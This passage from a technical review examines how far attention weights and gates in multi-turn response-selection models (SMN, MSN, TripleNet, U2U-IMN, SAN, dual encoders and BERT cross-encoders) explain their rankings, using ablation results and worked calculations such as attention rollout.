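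Gu and colleagues drew this gate for a response of three utterances. The first explains how Windows names its network connections, the second is "exactly!" and the third admits to not knowing how to do it. The gate values are larger for the first utterance, which Gu and colleagues consider the most informative, and they conclude that the network preserves more information from it. (An LSTM controls forgetting with a separate gate, so the input gate alone does not settle what survives.)

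Another variant replaces the LSTM with one fixed weight per position, learned in training and identical for all responses of the same length. For responses of three utterances, the weights are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, so the first utterance gets the most weight whatever it contains. These weights would have put the same utterance on top as the gate map did, without depending on the words. The variant also ranks slightly better than the LSTM, with an R10@1 of 0.762 against 0.758.

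### Replacing the GRU or adding weights to its states

If the gates matter much to SMN's ranking, a network without them should rank noticeably worse. Wu and colleagues replaced the second GRU with a multi-layer perceptron, which has no gates and no step-by-step state. In addition to the last-state version and SMN-dynamic, they tried a static version. It passes the sum w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ to the final step, using one learned weight per position that is the same for every conversation, whereas SMN-dynamic computes new weights for each one.

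| Version of SMN | R10@1 on Ubuntu | R10@1 on Douban |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron instead of the GRU | 0.716 | 0.220 |
| GRU, last state | 0.723 | 0.236 |
| GRU, static weights | 0.725 | 0.228 |
| GRU, dynamic weights | 0.726 | 0.233 |

Without the GRU, the model loses 0.7 points on Ubuntu, or about 350 of the 50,000 test contexts. The sister model loses even less, from 0.733 to 0.728. Wu and colleagues conclude that relationships among utterances are useful, which fairly describes a small but consistent loss. By comparison, replacing the similarity matrices lowered performance by 6.2 points.

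As with the matrices, the ablation compares separately trained networks, so it doesn't determine how much the original SMN relied on its gates. The perceptron may have learned another way to favour some utterances, for instance through separate weights for each position. But the ablation gives little support to the idea that the gate preserves the information from u1 despite four distracting utterances, because we would then expect a larger drop in performance.

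The static and dynamic weights change even less. Wu and colleagues suggest that the gates already select the useful signals, so attention has little left to add. In the longer article, they point to the length of the contexts. Ubuntu conversations average 10.1 turns, against 6.7 on Douban, so the last state may lose more of their early content. Utterances on Douban are longer and may bring in noise when more states are used.

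Both explanations are plausible, but the differences are so small that they hardly need explaining. The dynamic version leads by 150 contexts on Ubuntu, and the static version trails by about five conversations out of 667 on Douban. In the sister model, the three versions score 0.733, 0.734 and 0.733 on Ubuntu.

A map of the dynamic weights would also be easy to misread, because each weight belongs to a state, which contains more than one utterance. If the dynamic version put its entire weight on h₃, with the earlier gates of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the map would colour u3 black and leave the rest white. But in h₃, the content of u1 has a coefficient of 0.73, while the content of u3 has only 0.10.

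### Weights based on the last utterance

Later models rank the utterances more directly, often by their relation to the last one. In *Multi-hop Selector Network for Multi-turn Response Selection in Retrieval-based Chatbots*, Yuan, Lv and colleagues (2019) motivate this with a customer-service conversation about nuts. The customer first asks about discounts and learns of some coupons, then turns to nut clips and finally asks, "How many clips will you give?" SMN scores the correct reply, one clip for every package, at 0.832 and a reply that offers a coupon at 0.925. DAM makes the same mistake. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the coupon reply's larger overlap with the earlier turns.

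Their Multi-hop Selector Network (MSN) therefore reweights the context before it compares anything with the response. It uses the last utterance as a key and gives every utterance two scores:

- The word score comes from a table that compares the utterance's words with the key's words. The network keeps the largest value in each row and column, combines these values linearly and applies softmax across the utterances.
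- The utterance score is the cosine between the average word vector of the utterance and that of the key.

The selector's score is the mean of the two. Because a last utterance such as "ok" carries little information, MSN runs two further selectors whose keys average the last utterance with those just before it. It then combines the selectors' scores, using learned weights, into one number s per utterance. If the sigmoid σ(s) is below a threshold γ, MSN sets s to 0. It then multiplies all the utterance's word vectors by s.

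With the default threshold γ of 0.5, MSN keeps an utterance whenever its score s is at least 0, since σ(s) is then at least 0.5. The word score is always positive, so if the learned combining weights are positive too, an utterance can only be removed when its average vector points away from a key. At γ = 0.3, the cut-off for s is −0.85, but a single selector's score cannot fall below −0.5, so only unusually large or negative combining weights could remove an utterance. Yuan and colleagues found that 0.3 and 0.5 worked best on their development data, so MSN may do more rescaling than filtering.

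Rescaling still helps a good deal. On the E-commerce corpus, removing the selectors lowers R10@1 from 0.606 to 0.554, which means the model ranks the correct response first in 52 fewer of the 1,000 test contexts. The selector that uses only the last utterance as its key reaches 0.583, better than either of the other selectors alone. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the question-and-answer form of the shop's conversations, in which the last exchange depends little on distant turns. On Ubuntu, MSN outscores its rivals both in the normal test and when random context words contaminate the candidates.

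However, the last utterance scores high partly because of how the score is computed. The selector that uses this utterance as the key scores it by taking the cosine of its vector with itself, which is always 1, the maximum. On a map of these scores, the last utterance would be dark in every conversation.

Zhang and colleagues build in the same preference differently. They regard the last utterance as "the most important in dialogue", so their model, Deep Utterance Aggregation, concatenates its representation to that of every utterance and of the response. The model then applies attention within each combined text and uses the results for its second similarity matrix. The first matrix compares the original word embeddings.

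The model computes an attention weight for each utterance at the end, when the vectors for u1 also contain information from the last utterance. A large weight on u1 could therefore be due to the last utterance's words. The model outperforms SMN on Ubuntu, 0.752 to 0.726, but it adds several components, so the gain is not evidence for the utterance weights in particular.

*TripleNet* (Ma, Cui and colleagues, 2019) treats the last utterance as a third input, called the query, alongside the context and the response. In the paper's example, someone has trouble uninstalling a network scanner, and the last utterance is a question about whether it was a deb file (a Debian software package). The correct response says that it was another format. The wrong one gives an installation command, which a model could score highly because "install" occurs so often in the earlier turns.

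TripleNet computes attention between context and query, context and response, and query and response. For each pair, it turns a table of learned comparisons into two sets of attention weights, one for each direction. It then subtracts the resulting weighted mixture of the other text from each vector. Each text is in two pairs, so the network produces two new versions of it and adds them together. It repeats the process for characters, words, utterances and the context as a whole.

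Removing everything specific to the query lowers R10@1 on Ubuntu from 0.790 to 0.774, even though the last utterance stays in the context. Ma and colleagues take this as a reason to model the query separately.

Ma and colleagues openly report that their attention maps for the scanner example are less convincing. The query's attention to the context falls on "package", as one would hope. The context's attention to the query falls mostly on the word "a", which they explain by saying that "a" is next to "deb file" and that the LSTM mixes neighbouring words. The response's attention misses the important words of the query. They conclude that each map captures only some of the important information and that the model succeeds by combining all three. The explanation for "a" may be right, but a similar one would fit almost any word near "deb file", so the map could hardly have been evidence against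 the model.

### A built-in preference for nearby utterances

U2U-IMN takes distance into account explicitly. When it computes how much a context word i contributes to the new vector for a response word j, it uses

eᵢⱼ = softmax(−W Dᵢⱼ + B + cᵢᵀrⱼ)

where cᵢ and rⱼ are the vectors of the two words, Dᵢⱼ is the number of utterances between them, and W and B are single learned numbers. The softmax runs over all the context words. B is the same for all of them and cancels out.

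On the E-commerce corpus, the learned value of W is 0.536, so each additional utterance of distance multiplies a word's weight by e^(−0.536), or 0.585, before normalisation. If "clips" occurs in the last utterance and also four utterances earlier, and both occurrences match a response word equally well, the later one receives about 8.5 times the earlier one's weight. For the weights to be equal, the earlier occurrence's dot product would have to be larger by 2.14.

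The prior acts only in this direction on the E-commerce corpus. The model also computes weights over the response words for each context word, but there it treats the whole response as one utterance. All the response words are then equally far from a given context word, so the distance term cancels out, as B does. Two attention maps of the same conversation can thus differ because only one includes the distance preference.

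Since training could have set W to 0, its positive value is a finding of a kind. It indicates that, on average over this corpus, words from nearby utterances were more useful. An experiment by Ma and colleagues points the same way. They took the version of TripleNet that treats all utterances alike and retrained it with one of its twelve utterance positions left out each time. Without the last utterance, R10@1 fell by more than 6 points. The loss was small and stable for the positions before the ninth and rose steeply over the last three. (The last utterance always occupies position twelve, so shorter conversations presumably leave the early positions empty, which would explain some of the small losses.)

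The SMN gate map is unusual by that standard. It ranks the first utterance above the last one, "yes they all are", so it at least doesn't show a preference for recent turns.

### Why such weights reveal little about the response

A matching model ranks candidates, so an utterance affects the choice only to the extent that it helps one candidate more than another. The next table sorts the weights by the inputs the networks compute them from and by whether they change with the candidate. "Without" means the same model without the component, except that the last state replaces the weighted sum in the first row and the perceptron replaces the GRU in the last row.

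| Weight | Computed from | Changes with the candidate | R10@1 with | R10@1 without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMN, static weights (Ubuntu) | Position | No | 0.725 | 0.723 |
| U2U-IMN, distance term (E-commerce) | Position | No | 0.616 | 0.600 |
| MSN, selectors (E-commerce) | Similarity to the last utterances | No | 0.606 | 0.554 |
| TripleNet, attention between context and query (Ubuntu) | Similarity to the last utterance | Barely | 0.790 | 0.787 |
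| SMN, update gate (Ubuntu) | Matching vectors and stored state | Yes | 0.723 | 0.716 |

TripleNet's entry is "barely" because the response affects the attention between context and query only through a mark in the vectors of words that also occur in the response. Without this mark, the attention would be the same for all ten candidates.

Weights that ignore the candidate can still affect the ranking. In the nut conversation, reducing the weight of the turns about coupons would probably lower the coupon reply's score more than the clip reply's. The gain from MSN's selectors suggests that this happens often. But the selector scores show which turns resemble the end of the conversation. They don't depend on the response, so MSN multiplies the context by the same numbers for every candidate.

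A high weight on the last utterance is expected when the network computes its weights from distance or from similarity to that utterance, because the preference is built in, either fixed or adjustable in training through a single number. A high weight on an early utterance would be more interesting, because the match between the words would have had to outweigh the distance term. In U2U-IMN, one could separate word match from distance by plotting cᵢᵀrⱼ without the distance term −W Dᵢⱼ.

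The update gate is better suited than the other weights in the table to explaining a response's rank, because it is computed from matching vectors that depend on the response. Wu and colleagues plotted it only for the correct response. If a wrong candidate produced the same pattern, with the gate open for u1 and almost closed for the other utterances, the plot would show how the GRU processes this context but not why the correct response ranked first.

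## Attention weights over words, and training them to be readable

Most of the utterance weights above stay the same for every candidate, but attention over single words can change with each word of the response. SMN's sister model, the Sequential Attention Network (SAN), works this way, and Wu and colleagues published a map of its weights for the unzipping conversation. Other researchers added attention to dual encoders, and one group changed the training to make such maps easier to read.

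### Weights from each response word

With aᵢ and bⱼ again standing for the embeddings of an utterance word and a response word, SAN gives each pair of words a number ωᵢⱼ and then applies softmax over the words of the utterance:

ωᵢⱼ = vᵀ tanh(aᵢᵀ W bⱼ + k)

αᵢⱼ = exp(ωᵢⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(ωᵢⱼ)

The network learns the matrix W and the vectors v and k. (The preprint prints the first of its two softmax sums over the wrong index, but the version for segments has it right.)

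SAN mixes the utterance's embeddings in proportion to these weights and multiplies the mixture, entry by entry, with the embedding of the response word:

tⱼ = (Σᵢ αᵢⱼ aᵢ) ⊙ bⱼ

The model repeats the procedure with GRU states instead of embeddings, which produces a second set of weights for segments. Another GRU then processes the joined results in the order of the response words, and its last state is the matching vector for that utterance.

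Wu and colleagues report that words such as "zip" and "file" and the segment "unzip many rar" get high weights, while function words like "that" and "for" get lower ones. They caution that the colours show smaller gaps between high and low values than SMN's similarity matrices do, because the weights are normalised.

That is true of absolute gaps, since no weight can exceed 1. But softmax can widen the ratio between two values, as it can in DAM's maps. If SAN's weights for a response word really are close together, the ω values must be too, and the mixture is not far from a plain average of the utterance's words. The printed colours alone are not enough to tell how close it is.

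Normalisation also makes colours hard to compare between utterances. For each response word, the weights within an utterance add up to 1, so the two words of "okay how?" average 0.5, while the words of a ten-word utterance average 0.1. The row of a useless utterance can be blank in SMN's matrices, but in SAN the words of "okay how?" receive as much total weight as the question about rar files, and the network can only discount the utterance at a later stage.

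SAN also lacks the bottleneck that SMN's matrices create. Its weighted mixture includes the embeddings themselves, so two contexts with identical attention weights can get very different scores. Even a complete set of attention maps would therefore leave out much of the information the network uses.

The ablations suggest that SAN's segment map deserves more interest than its word map. On Ubuntu, SAN has an R10@1 of 0.733 with both sets of weights, while retrained models score 0.729 with the segment weights alone and 0.713 with the word weights alone. The word map is easier to read because each row stands for a single word, whereas a row labelled "rar" in the segment map covers everything up to "rar", as in SMN's M2.

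### Attention added to a dual encoder

A dual encoder compresses the context into one vector, and attention can let the response influence that vector. *Improving Response Selection in Multi-turn Dialogue Systems by Incorporating Domain Knowledge* (Chaudhuri, Lehmann and colleagues, 2018) adds this kind of attention to the dual encoder of Lowe and colleagues. A GRU encodes the whole response as a vector r. Each context word, with hidden state hₜ, gets a weight proportional to exp(hₜᵀ W r), and the weighted sum of the hidden states replaces the final state as the summary of the context. The model computes a new summary of the response in the same way, with weights that depend on the context.

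On Ubuntu, attention raised R10@1 from 0.678 to 0.739 with a bidirectional GRU and from 0.685 to 0.712 with an ordinary one. Adding a component that supplies descriptions of Unix commands in the response brought the score to 0.747.

Each context word here has one weight for the whole response, so a map of these weights could not show which response word was responsible. Chaudhuri and colleagues published a map of the response words only, in which technical terms such as "lspci", "traceroute" and "shutdown" stand out. In one conversation, about a Sony laptop that does not turn off, the correct response contains "shutdown" twice. The second occurrence, a command, gets a higher weight than the first, an ordinary use of the word. Chaudhuri and colleagues take such cases as evidence that the model can focus on words relevant to the context.

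The example is weaker evidence than it looks, because the network compares both occurrences with the same context vector. The difference between their weights must therefore originate in the neighbouring words of the response. A map of the same response beside an unrelated conversation would show whether the laptop problem contributed to the difference. The model's errors suggest another possible explanation, a general preference for technical or detailed responses. The model sometimes chose a long set of instructions when the correct response was something like "hmm! ok". On average, though, the chosen responses carried only slightly more information than the correct ones, 9.34 bits against 9.25.

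### The attentive dual encoder, step by step

Neither of these models was trained to make its map readable. Li, Li and colleagues (2019), a different team from the one with the slow-laptop example, made a readable map one of their goals in *Toward Interpretability of Dual-Encoder Models for Dialogue Response Suggestions*. They want developers to be able to debug the model and users to understand why it suggests a response.

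Their attentive dual encoder starts with two transformers, which are networks built from layers of self-attention. Each has three layers and is much smaller than BERT, which is also a transformer. One produces a vector hᵢ for each context word, and the other produces a vector gⱼ for each response word. The model then computes the score in five steps.

1. The model fills a similarity matrix with cosines: S[i, j] = cos(hᵢ, gⱼ).
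2. For each context word, it applies softmax across the response words and keeps only the largest share: pᵢ = maxⱼ (exp(S[i, j]) / Σⱼ exp(S[i, j])).
3. It applies softmax again, this time across the context words, to get the attention weights: aᵢ = exp(pᵢ) / Σᵢ exp(pᵢ).
4. It adds up the context vectors with these weights to get c = Σᵢ aᵢhᵢ, and treats the response in the same way to get r.
5. The score is the dot product of c and r.

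The matrix is meant to find words with strong connections across the two texts, but step 2 measures how far a context word's match is concentrated on one response word. If the response has ten words, a context word that has a cosine of 0.9 with all of them gets a p of 0.10, the lowest possible value. A context word that has a cosine of 0.3 with one of them and 0 with the rest gets 0.13. The second word therefore gets the larger attention weight, although all its matches are weaker.

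The design also loses some of a dual encoder's speed. A system can still store the word vectors of every response in advance, but it has to compute the weighted sums for each pair of context and response.

### A penalty and a link to the embeddings

Li and colleagues saw two obstacles to a readable attention map. First, ordinary training rewards correct rankings but doesn't directly constrain the weights, so uninformative words can get high ones. In their opening example, from a conversation about a difficult family, the words shaded dark for high weight include "about" and "perhaps". Second, a transformer mixes information from neighbouring words into every vector, so a weight on one position no longer clearly belongs to one word.

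Against the first they added a penalty to the training objective. They call 1 − aᵢ the non-attention weight of a word and use it to build a second summary of the context:

h̄ = Σᵢ (1 − aᵢ) hᵢ

Ideally, this vector contains only what the model can ignore, so it should carry little information about the correct response. The penalty is therefore the mutual information between h̄ and the response, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Calculating it exactly is impractical for such long vectors, so an additional network learns to distinguish true pairs of h̄ and response from mismatched ones. Its success provides an estimate of the mutual information, which the two encoders learn to reduce.

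To counter the mixing, the model adds a residual link that carries the raw word embeddings past the transformer. A simple layer converts each embedding into a vector eᵢ′ of the same length as hᵢ, and the model replaces hᵢ with αhᵢ + (1 − α)eᵢ′, so part of each position's vector comes from its own word alone. Here α is a single number chosen using the validation data and is unrelated to SAN's weights.

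### Accuracy with and without the additions

Li and colleagues tested the versions on two data sets, Persona and Ubuntu. Persona contains conversations originally published for work on personalised chatbots. For each test conversation, the model ranks the true response among 19 random ones from other conversations. The Ubuntu test is much harder than the usual one with ten candidates, because the model ranks the 1,000 most common responses in the corpus. It includes only conversations whose true response is among those 1,000. The table gives Recall@1, the percentage of cases in which the model ranks the true response first.

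| Version | Persona | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5 | 0.1 |
| Plain dual encoder | 35.2 | 7.6 |
| With attention | 35.8 | 15.9 |
| With attention and penalty | 38.0 | 16.0 |
| With attention and embedding link | 36.2 | 15.3 |
| With attention and both additions | 38.1 | 15.6 |

Attention doubles the result on Ubuntu but adds only 0.6 points on Persona. If each of the 968 Persona test conversations supplies one case, that is a difference of about six cases. The penalty adds roughly two points on Persona and almost nothing on Ubuntu. The embedding link makes very little difference on either dataset, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, and on Ubuntu the versions with it do slightly worse.

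The large gain on Ubuntu may come from replacing the cosine with a dot product rather than from attention. On this data set, the final score is the model's score plus the logarithm of the response's frequency in the training data. The plain dual encoder, as printed, uses the cosine between two averages as its score, so two candidates' scores can differ by at most 2. A response more than e² (about 7.4) times as frequent as another will therefore always rank above it, whatever the conversation is about. The attentive version uses a dot product, which has no such limit and can outweigh the frequencies. The table doesn't include a plain dual encoder with a dot product, which is the comparison needed to isolate the effect of attention.

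The frequency term is the same for every conversation, so a map of the context words cannot explain the part of an Ubuntu ranking that comes from this term.

### How far apart the weights can be

The printed equations tightly limit how much the attention weights can differ. Li and colleagues do not calculate this limit, but doing so takes only a little arithmetic.

For a ten-word response, a context word's p is lowest when it matches all ten words equally well, which gives 1/10. It is highest when the cosine is 1 for one response word and −1 for the other nine:

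e¹ / (e¹ + 9e⁻¹) ≈ 0.451

Step 3 raises e to the power of these values, so the ratio of the largest possible weight to the smallest is e^(0.451 − 0.1), or about 1.42. More ordinary cosines give a much smaller ratio. For example, a word with a cosine of 0.8 for one response word and 0.2 for the others has a p of 0.168, so its weight is 7% above the minimum. With a one-word response, every context word gets the same weight.

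The second softmax causes most of the flattening. Since p is itself a share, it lies between 0.1 and 1 for a ten-word response, so the ratio can be no more than e^0.9, or 2.46, however sharply the first softmax separates the words.

A 7% difference between attention weights can be invisible on a heat map or appear as white against black, depending on the colour scale. If white marks the smallest weight in the picture and black the largest, nearly equal weights will look sharply different. If the scale is fixed from 0 to 1, they will all look pale. A numbered colour bar would remove the ambiguity.

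The same limit also affects the penalty. In a 40-word context, equal weights would be 0.025 each. With the ten-word response, a word's weight can only range from 0.018 to 0.035, so the non-attention weight 1 − a is between 0.965 and 0.982 for every word in the context, even the most important one.

This means that h̄, which should contain only the unimportant words, contains all the words in almost equal measure. If the attention weights were exactly equal, c would be the average of the 40 word vectors and h̄ would be 39 times that average, so both would carry the same information. Training would then push the encoders to make that information both useful for finding the response and, because of the penalty, useless for it. With slightly unequal weights, both goals are possible in principle, but only if the word vectors almost cancel out in h̄ and still leave something useful in c.

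So the penalty, as printed, can do little through the weights to separate important words from unimportant ones. It can still change the word vectors, because it trains the encoders too. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement in accuracy to the exclusion of irrelevant words, and also mention a reduction in overfitting, where a network memorises its training examples. Reduced overfitting alone could explain the two extra points on Persona.

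All of this assumes that the code follows the equations. It could easily differ, for instance by multiplying p by a large constant before the second softmax, and then neither limit would hold. The map could also show p instead of the final weights. With a ten-word response, the values of p can range from 0.10 to 0.45, so the contrast would be visible without exaggerating the scale. Printing the final weights as numbers for one conversation would be enough to find out.

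### One conversation in three versions

Li and colleagues compare their maps on a single Persona conversation, in which someone complains that friends treat them unfairly. The three panels are labelled as the model with attention only, with the embedding link, and with both additions. The main caption describes the first two as versions of the standard dual encoder, but that model has no attention weights to draw, so the panel labels are probably correct.

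With attention only, nearly all the words have similar weights. The paper's explanation is that the encoders mix word information. Another possible cause is the use of two softmaxes in a row, which would flatten the weights even if the encoders mixed nothing. With the embedding link, the words become easier to tell apart, but "excelling" stands out most. With both additions, the emphasis moves to words that are more reasonable, according to the paper.

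Li and colleagues use human intuition to judge what is "reasonable", listing the words a person would expect: "buy beer", "nerd" and "friends" in the context, and "nothing wrong", "math" and "science" in the response. By that standard, attending to "excelling" is a mistake, which they attribute to unconstrained attention. But "excelling" could well help a model connect a conversation about being a nerd with a response about maths and science. If the model did rely on it, the second map was more faithful to that model, and the penalty replaced it with a more plausible one. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the comparison measures plausibility but not faithfulness.

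There is also no panel for the penalty without the embedding link, so the three panels cannot show whether the third map is clear because of the penalty alone or because of the two combined.

Adding the embedding link changed the attention map from almost uniform to visibly uneven, while accuracy moved by less than a point on both data sets. The model with the link may depend on different words and happen to rank about as well, or both models may depend on much the same words and the link changed only how clearly the weights show them. As with SMN's ablations, overall accuracy is not enough to distinguish these explanations. Deleting "nerd" from the context and comparing how far each model's score drops would be a first step toward distinguishing them.

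### Later attempts to train readable weights

Li and colleagues left "a more rigorous study" of the maps to future work, and no such study of this model seems to have appeared. *Local Explanation of Dialogue Response Generation* is on a related subject, but it explains responses that a model generates, by looking for interactions between segments of the input and the output, and does not deal with the weights of a matching model.

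Researchers in text classification, where a network assigns a label to a single text, addressed the underlying problem more directly. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) investigates whether attention is unfaithful because training has no objective for individual words, and proposes several forms of regularisation (extra terms or constraints in training) to correct this. Like the embedding link, this approach tries to keep each vector tied to its own word. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) instead adds task information to the attention weights and aims to do so for several kinds of encoder. Both papers aim for faithfulness, which a reader's list of expected words cannot measure. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) names a different aim,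 plausibility, in its title.

The most recent work tries to remove most attention connections. Softmax never produces a weight of exactly 0, so every word in a conventional attention map contributes at least a little. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) continues training an existing transformer with a penalty on the number of attention connections, while requiring it to keep its original performance. In models with up to 7 billion parameters, about 0.4% of the connections were enough to keep the original pretraining loss, the measure of error from the model's first training. In a 100-token text where each token can draw on itself and earlier tokens, that rate would leave about 20 of the 5,050 possible connections in one set of attention weights.

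An attention weight of exactly 0 supports a firmer conclusion than a small weight does. It means that nothing passes directly from one position to the other at that point in the network, although information may still travel through other positions. The attentive dual encoder doesn't allow a comparable conclusion, because the least important of 40 words still has at least half the weight of the most important one.

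*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into the inner workings of AI models, concludes that performance stays close to the original after such training, and lists the need to fine-tune a trained language model as the method's main limitation. The experiments used language models, so it is unclear whether a response-selection model would tolerate as much pruning. The extra training also changes the model's parameters, so an attention map from the pruned network may not show which words the original network relied on.

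## Attention maps in BERT-type matching models

SAN computes one set of attention weights over words and one over segments, and each has a known role in the matching. A BERT cross-encoder computes far more weights, and none of them is specifically for comparing context and response. The model computes the score only from the final vector of the opening marker (the CLS token), so any information it uses from the drum conversation must reach that position. Separators (SEP tokens) follow the context and the response, and Whang and colleagues also add a special marker after every utterance to show where each turn ends.

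### Twelve layers of twelve heads

The standard model, BERT-base, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. A head is a small attention mechanism with its own learned parameters. It processes token i in three steps.

1. Each head converts every token's current vector into three vectors of 64 numbers, known as the query q, the key k and the value v.
2. The head computes qᵢᵀkⱼ / √64 for every token j and applies softmax to get the attention weights αᵢⱼ.
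3. It adds up the value vectors with these weights, and a learned matrix converts the sum to the full length of 768 numbers.

The rest of the layer works as in DAM. It adds the results of all twelve heads to the token's old vector (the residual connection), rescales the sum, and passes it through a small feed-forward network.

Step 2 fills one attention matrix per head, so a single input produces 144 matrices. With 512 tokens, each matrix contains 262,144 weights, for a total of about 38 million, compared with SMN's 748 cells for the whole unzipping conversation.

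Since the score is computed from the opening marker's last-layer output, one could draw only that marker's row of the last layer's attention maps. That still leaves twelve rows, one for each attention head, and in BERT before any task-specific training they are not very selective. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens through BERT-base in *What Does BERT Look At?* In the last layer, the opening marker's attention was on average about as broad as an even spread over 49 tokens.

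Other heads are more selective, and some have recognisable functions. In one head of layer 8, a direct object gives its largest weight to its verb in 86.8% of cases. A head in layer 5 links a later mention of a person or thing to an earlier one in 65% of cases. Four heads put more than half of their attention on the previous token.

Anyone searching 144 heads for a map that connects "drum" in the context with "drum" in the response will probably find one. Clark and colleagues guarded against such selection by comparing each head with a fixed rule, such as always choosing the next word. For nouns that modify other nouns, the best head was right in 70.4% of cases and the fixed rule in 70.2%, so this head's map is little evidence of more than a preference for the neighbouring word. A map from a matching model needs a similar control, such as the same head's average pattern over many conversations.

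### Mixed vectors behind the word labels

As in DAM, a column labelled "drum" represents that word alone at the start, but a mixture of tokens in later layers. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) estimated this mixing by using gradients to measure how strongly a small change to each input token affects a later vector. The inputs averaged 58 tokens. After the first layer of BERT-base, a token's own input accounted for a median of 30.6% of the total influence on its vector. The median fell to 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after the last layer, where another token had more influence than the original one in about 30% of cases.

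Late-layer vectors still carry information about the original word, however. If all 58 tokens contributed equally, each would account for only 1.7%, and Brunner and colleagues could still identify 93% of the original tokens from the last layer's vectors. The label "drum" in a late layer is therefore still meaningful, but a large weight there may reflect "class" or "Shanghai" as much as "drum". Most of the influence from other tokens came from nearby ones, so a late-layer map is probably more reliable for locating the phrase than the exact word.

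Brunner and colleagues also proved that different attention weights can produce exactly the same output. Suppose each value vector were a single number and three tokens had the values 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give a weighted sum of 2, as do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The middle token would look dominant on the first attention map and least important on the second, although the rest of the network would receive the same number. With value vectors of 64 numbers, alternative weights with the same output exist whenever the input has more than 65 tokens, a length that a ten-turn conversation can easily exceed.

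Despite the proof, the model computes one definite set of weights for each input, but part of each set has no effect on later computation. Brunner and colleagues subtract this part and call the remainder effective attention. It equals the ordinary weights for inputs of fewer than 64 tokens and differs from them more as inputs get longer. In the middle layers, the subtraction removes a prominent peak in the attention to separators.

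### Separators and short value vectors

In layers 6 to 10 of BERT-base, more than half of all attention goes to the separator tokens. If the weights were equal, a token that occurs twice in a 128-token passage would get about 1.6%. The separators direct more than 90% of their own attention to separators. This counts against an explanation Clark and colleagues considered, that separators collect a summary of the text for other tokens to use, because they should then attend widely to the text.

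They therefore suggest that a head attends to a separator when its function does not apply, which they call a "no-op". In the head that links objects to verbs, for example, words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator. A gradient-based check also indicated that, from layer 5 onwards, small changes in attention to the separator would barely affect BERT's predictions.

The separators make attention maps awkward to draw. Suppose a head gives 0.90 to the separators, 0.06 to "drum" and 0.04 to everything else. On a scale from 0 to 1, "drum" is almost invisible. Leaving out the separators and rescaling the remaining weights raises "drum" to 0.60, which makes a mostly inactive head appear to single out the decisive word.

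A large weight can add little if the vector it multiplies is short. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposes measuring a token's contribution by the length of the whole product, ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖, where f(xⱼ) is token j's value vector after the matrix in step 3 is applied. A weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.5 contributes 0.3, whereas a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 4 contributes 0.8.

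In BERT-base, separators that receive more attention weight tend to have shorter vectors, so separators contribute little overall. The rank correlation between weight and length is −0.69 for separators, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Kobayashi and colleagues take this as support for the no-op explanation.

Vector length also distinguishes rare words from common ones. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and the length of its vector is 0.75, while rarity and attention weight are almost unrelated (0.06). A map of the weights could therefore show "the" and "drum" in the same colour even though "drum" adds more to the result. Correcting for length often makes a modest difference, because lengths within a head typically vary by only about 22% around their average. It matters most for separators, punctuation and very common words, and less for comparing "drum" with "lesson". Length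 also does not capture direction, and two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out when the head adds them.

### The share that bypasses attention

An attention map leaves out the residual connection, which carries a token's old vector past the attention heads. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021), the same team estimated how much of a token's new vector comes from other tokens at each layer. The table gives averages for BERT-base, starting with the attention weights alone and ending with everything up to the layer's first rescaling.

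| What the calculation includes | Share from other tokens |
|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% |
| Weights and vector lengths | 85.2% |
| Weights, with half the total assigned to the residual connection | 48.6% |
| Weights, vector lengths and the actual residual connection | 22.3% |
| The same, plus rescaling | 18.8% |

Judging by the attention weights alone, attention replaces almost all of a token's content at every layer. When the rest of the layer's computation is included, more than four fifths of the content stays on average, and the replaced share ranges from 1.3% to 61.3%. An attention map therefore shows how the smaller part of the update is divided among the tokens.

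This seems to conflict with Brunner and colleagues' finding that a token's own input has a share of only 30.6% after one layer, but the measures differ. Kobayashi and colleagues compare vector lengths and leave out the feed-forward network, whereas Brunner and colleagues measure sensitivity through the whole layer. Small amounts of mixing also accumulate across layers. If each of twelve layers kept 81.2% of a token's content and none of the rest came back, about 8% would remain at the end.

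### Attention rollout on three tokens

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to trace attention in the upper layers back to the input tokens. Their method, attention rollout, combines all the matrices into one:

1. For each layer, average the attention matrices of all heads into one matrix W.
2. Allow for the residual connection by computing A = 0.5W + 0.5I. Here I is the identity matrix, which has 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere.
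3. Multiply the matrices of all L layers in order: R = A_L × … × A₂ × A₁.

Each entry R[i, j] is the sum, over all routes from input token j to the final vector of token i, of the product of the weights along each route. For a matching model, the relevant row is the opening marker's.

An example network has two layers and three tokens: the marker, "drum" and "lessons". Each row below gives the averaged attention weights in layer 1 from one token to all three.

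| | marker | drum | lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| marker | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| drum | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| lessons | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

In layer 2, the marker puts 0.2 of its attention on itself, 0.2 on "drum" and 0.6 on "lessons". A map of the last layer would therefore show "lessons" as three times as important as "drum".

Step 2 changes the marker's row in layer 2 to 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. In layer 1, the three rows become (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.4, 0.55). Multiplying the matrices gives the marker's row of R:

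- drum: 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.27
- lessons: 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.23
- marker: 0.50

Now "drum" is ahead. The largest part of its total, 0.12, comes through the vector for "lessons", which incorporated much of "drum" in layer 1.

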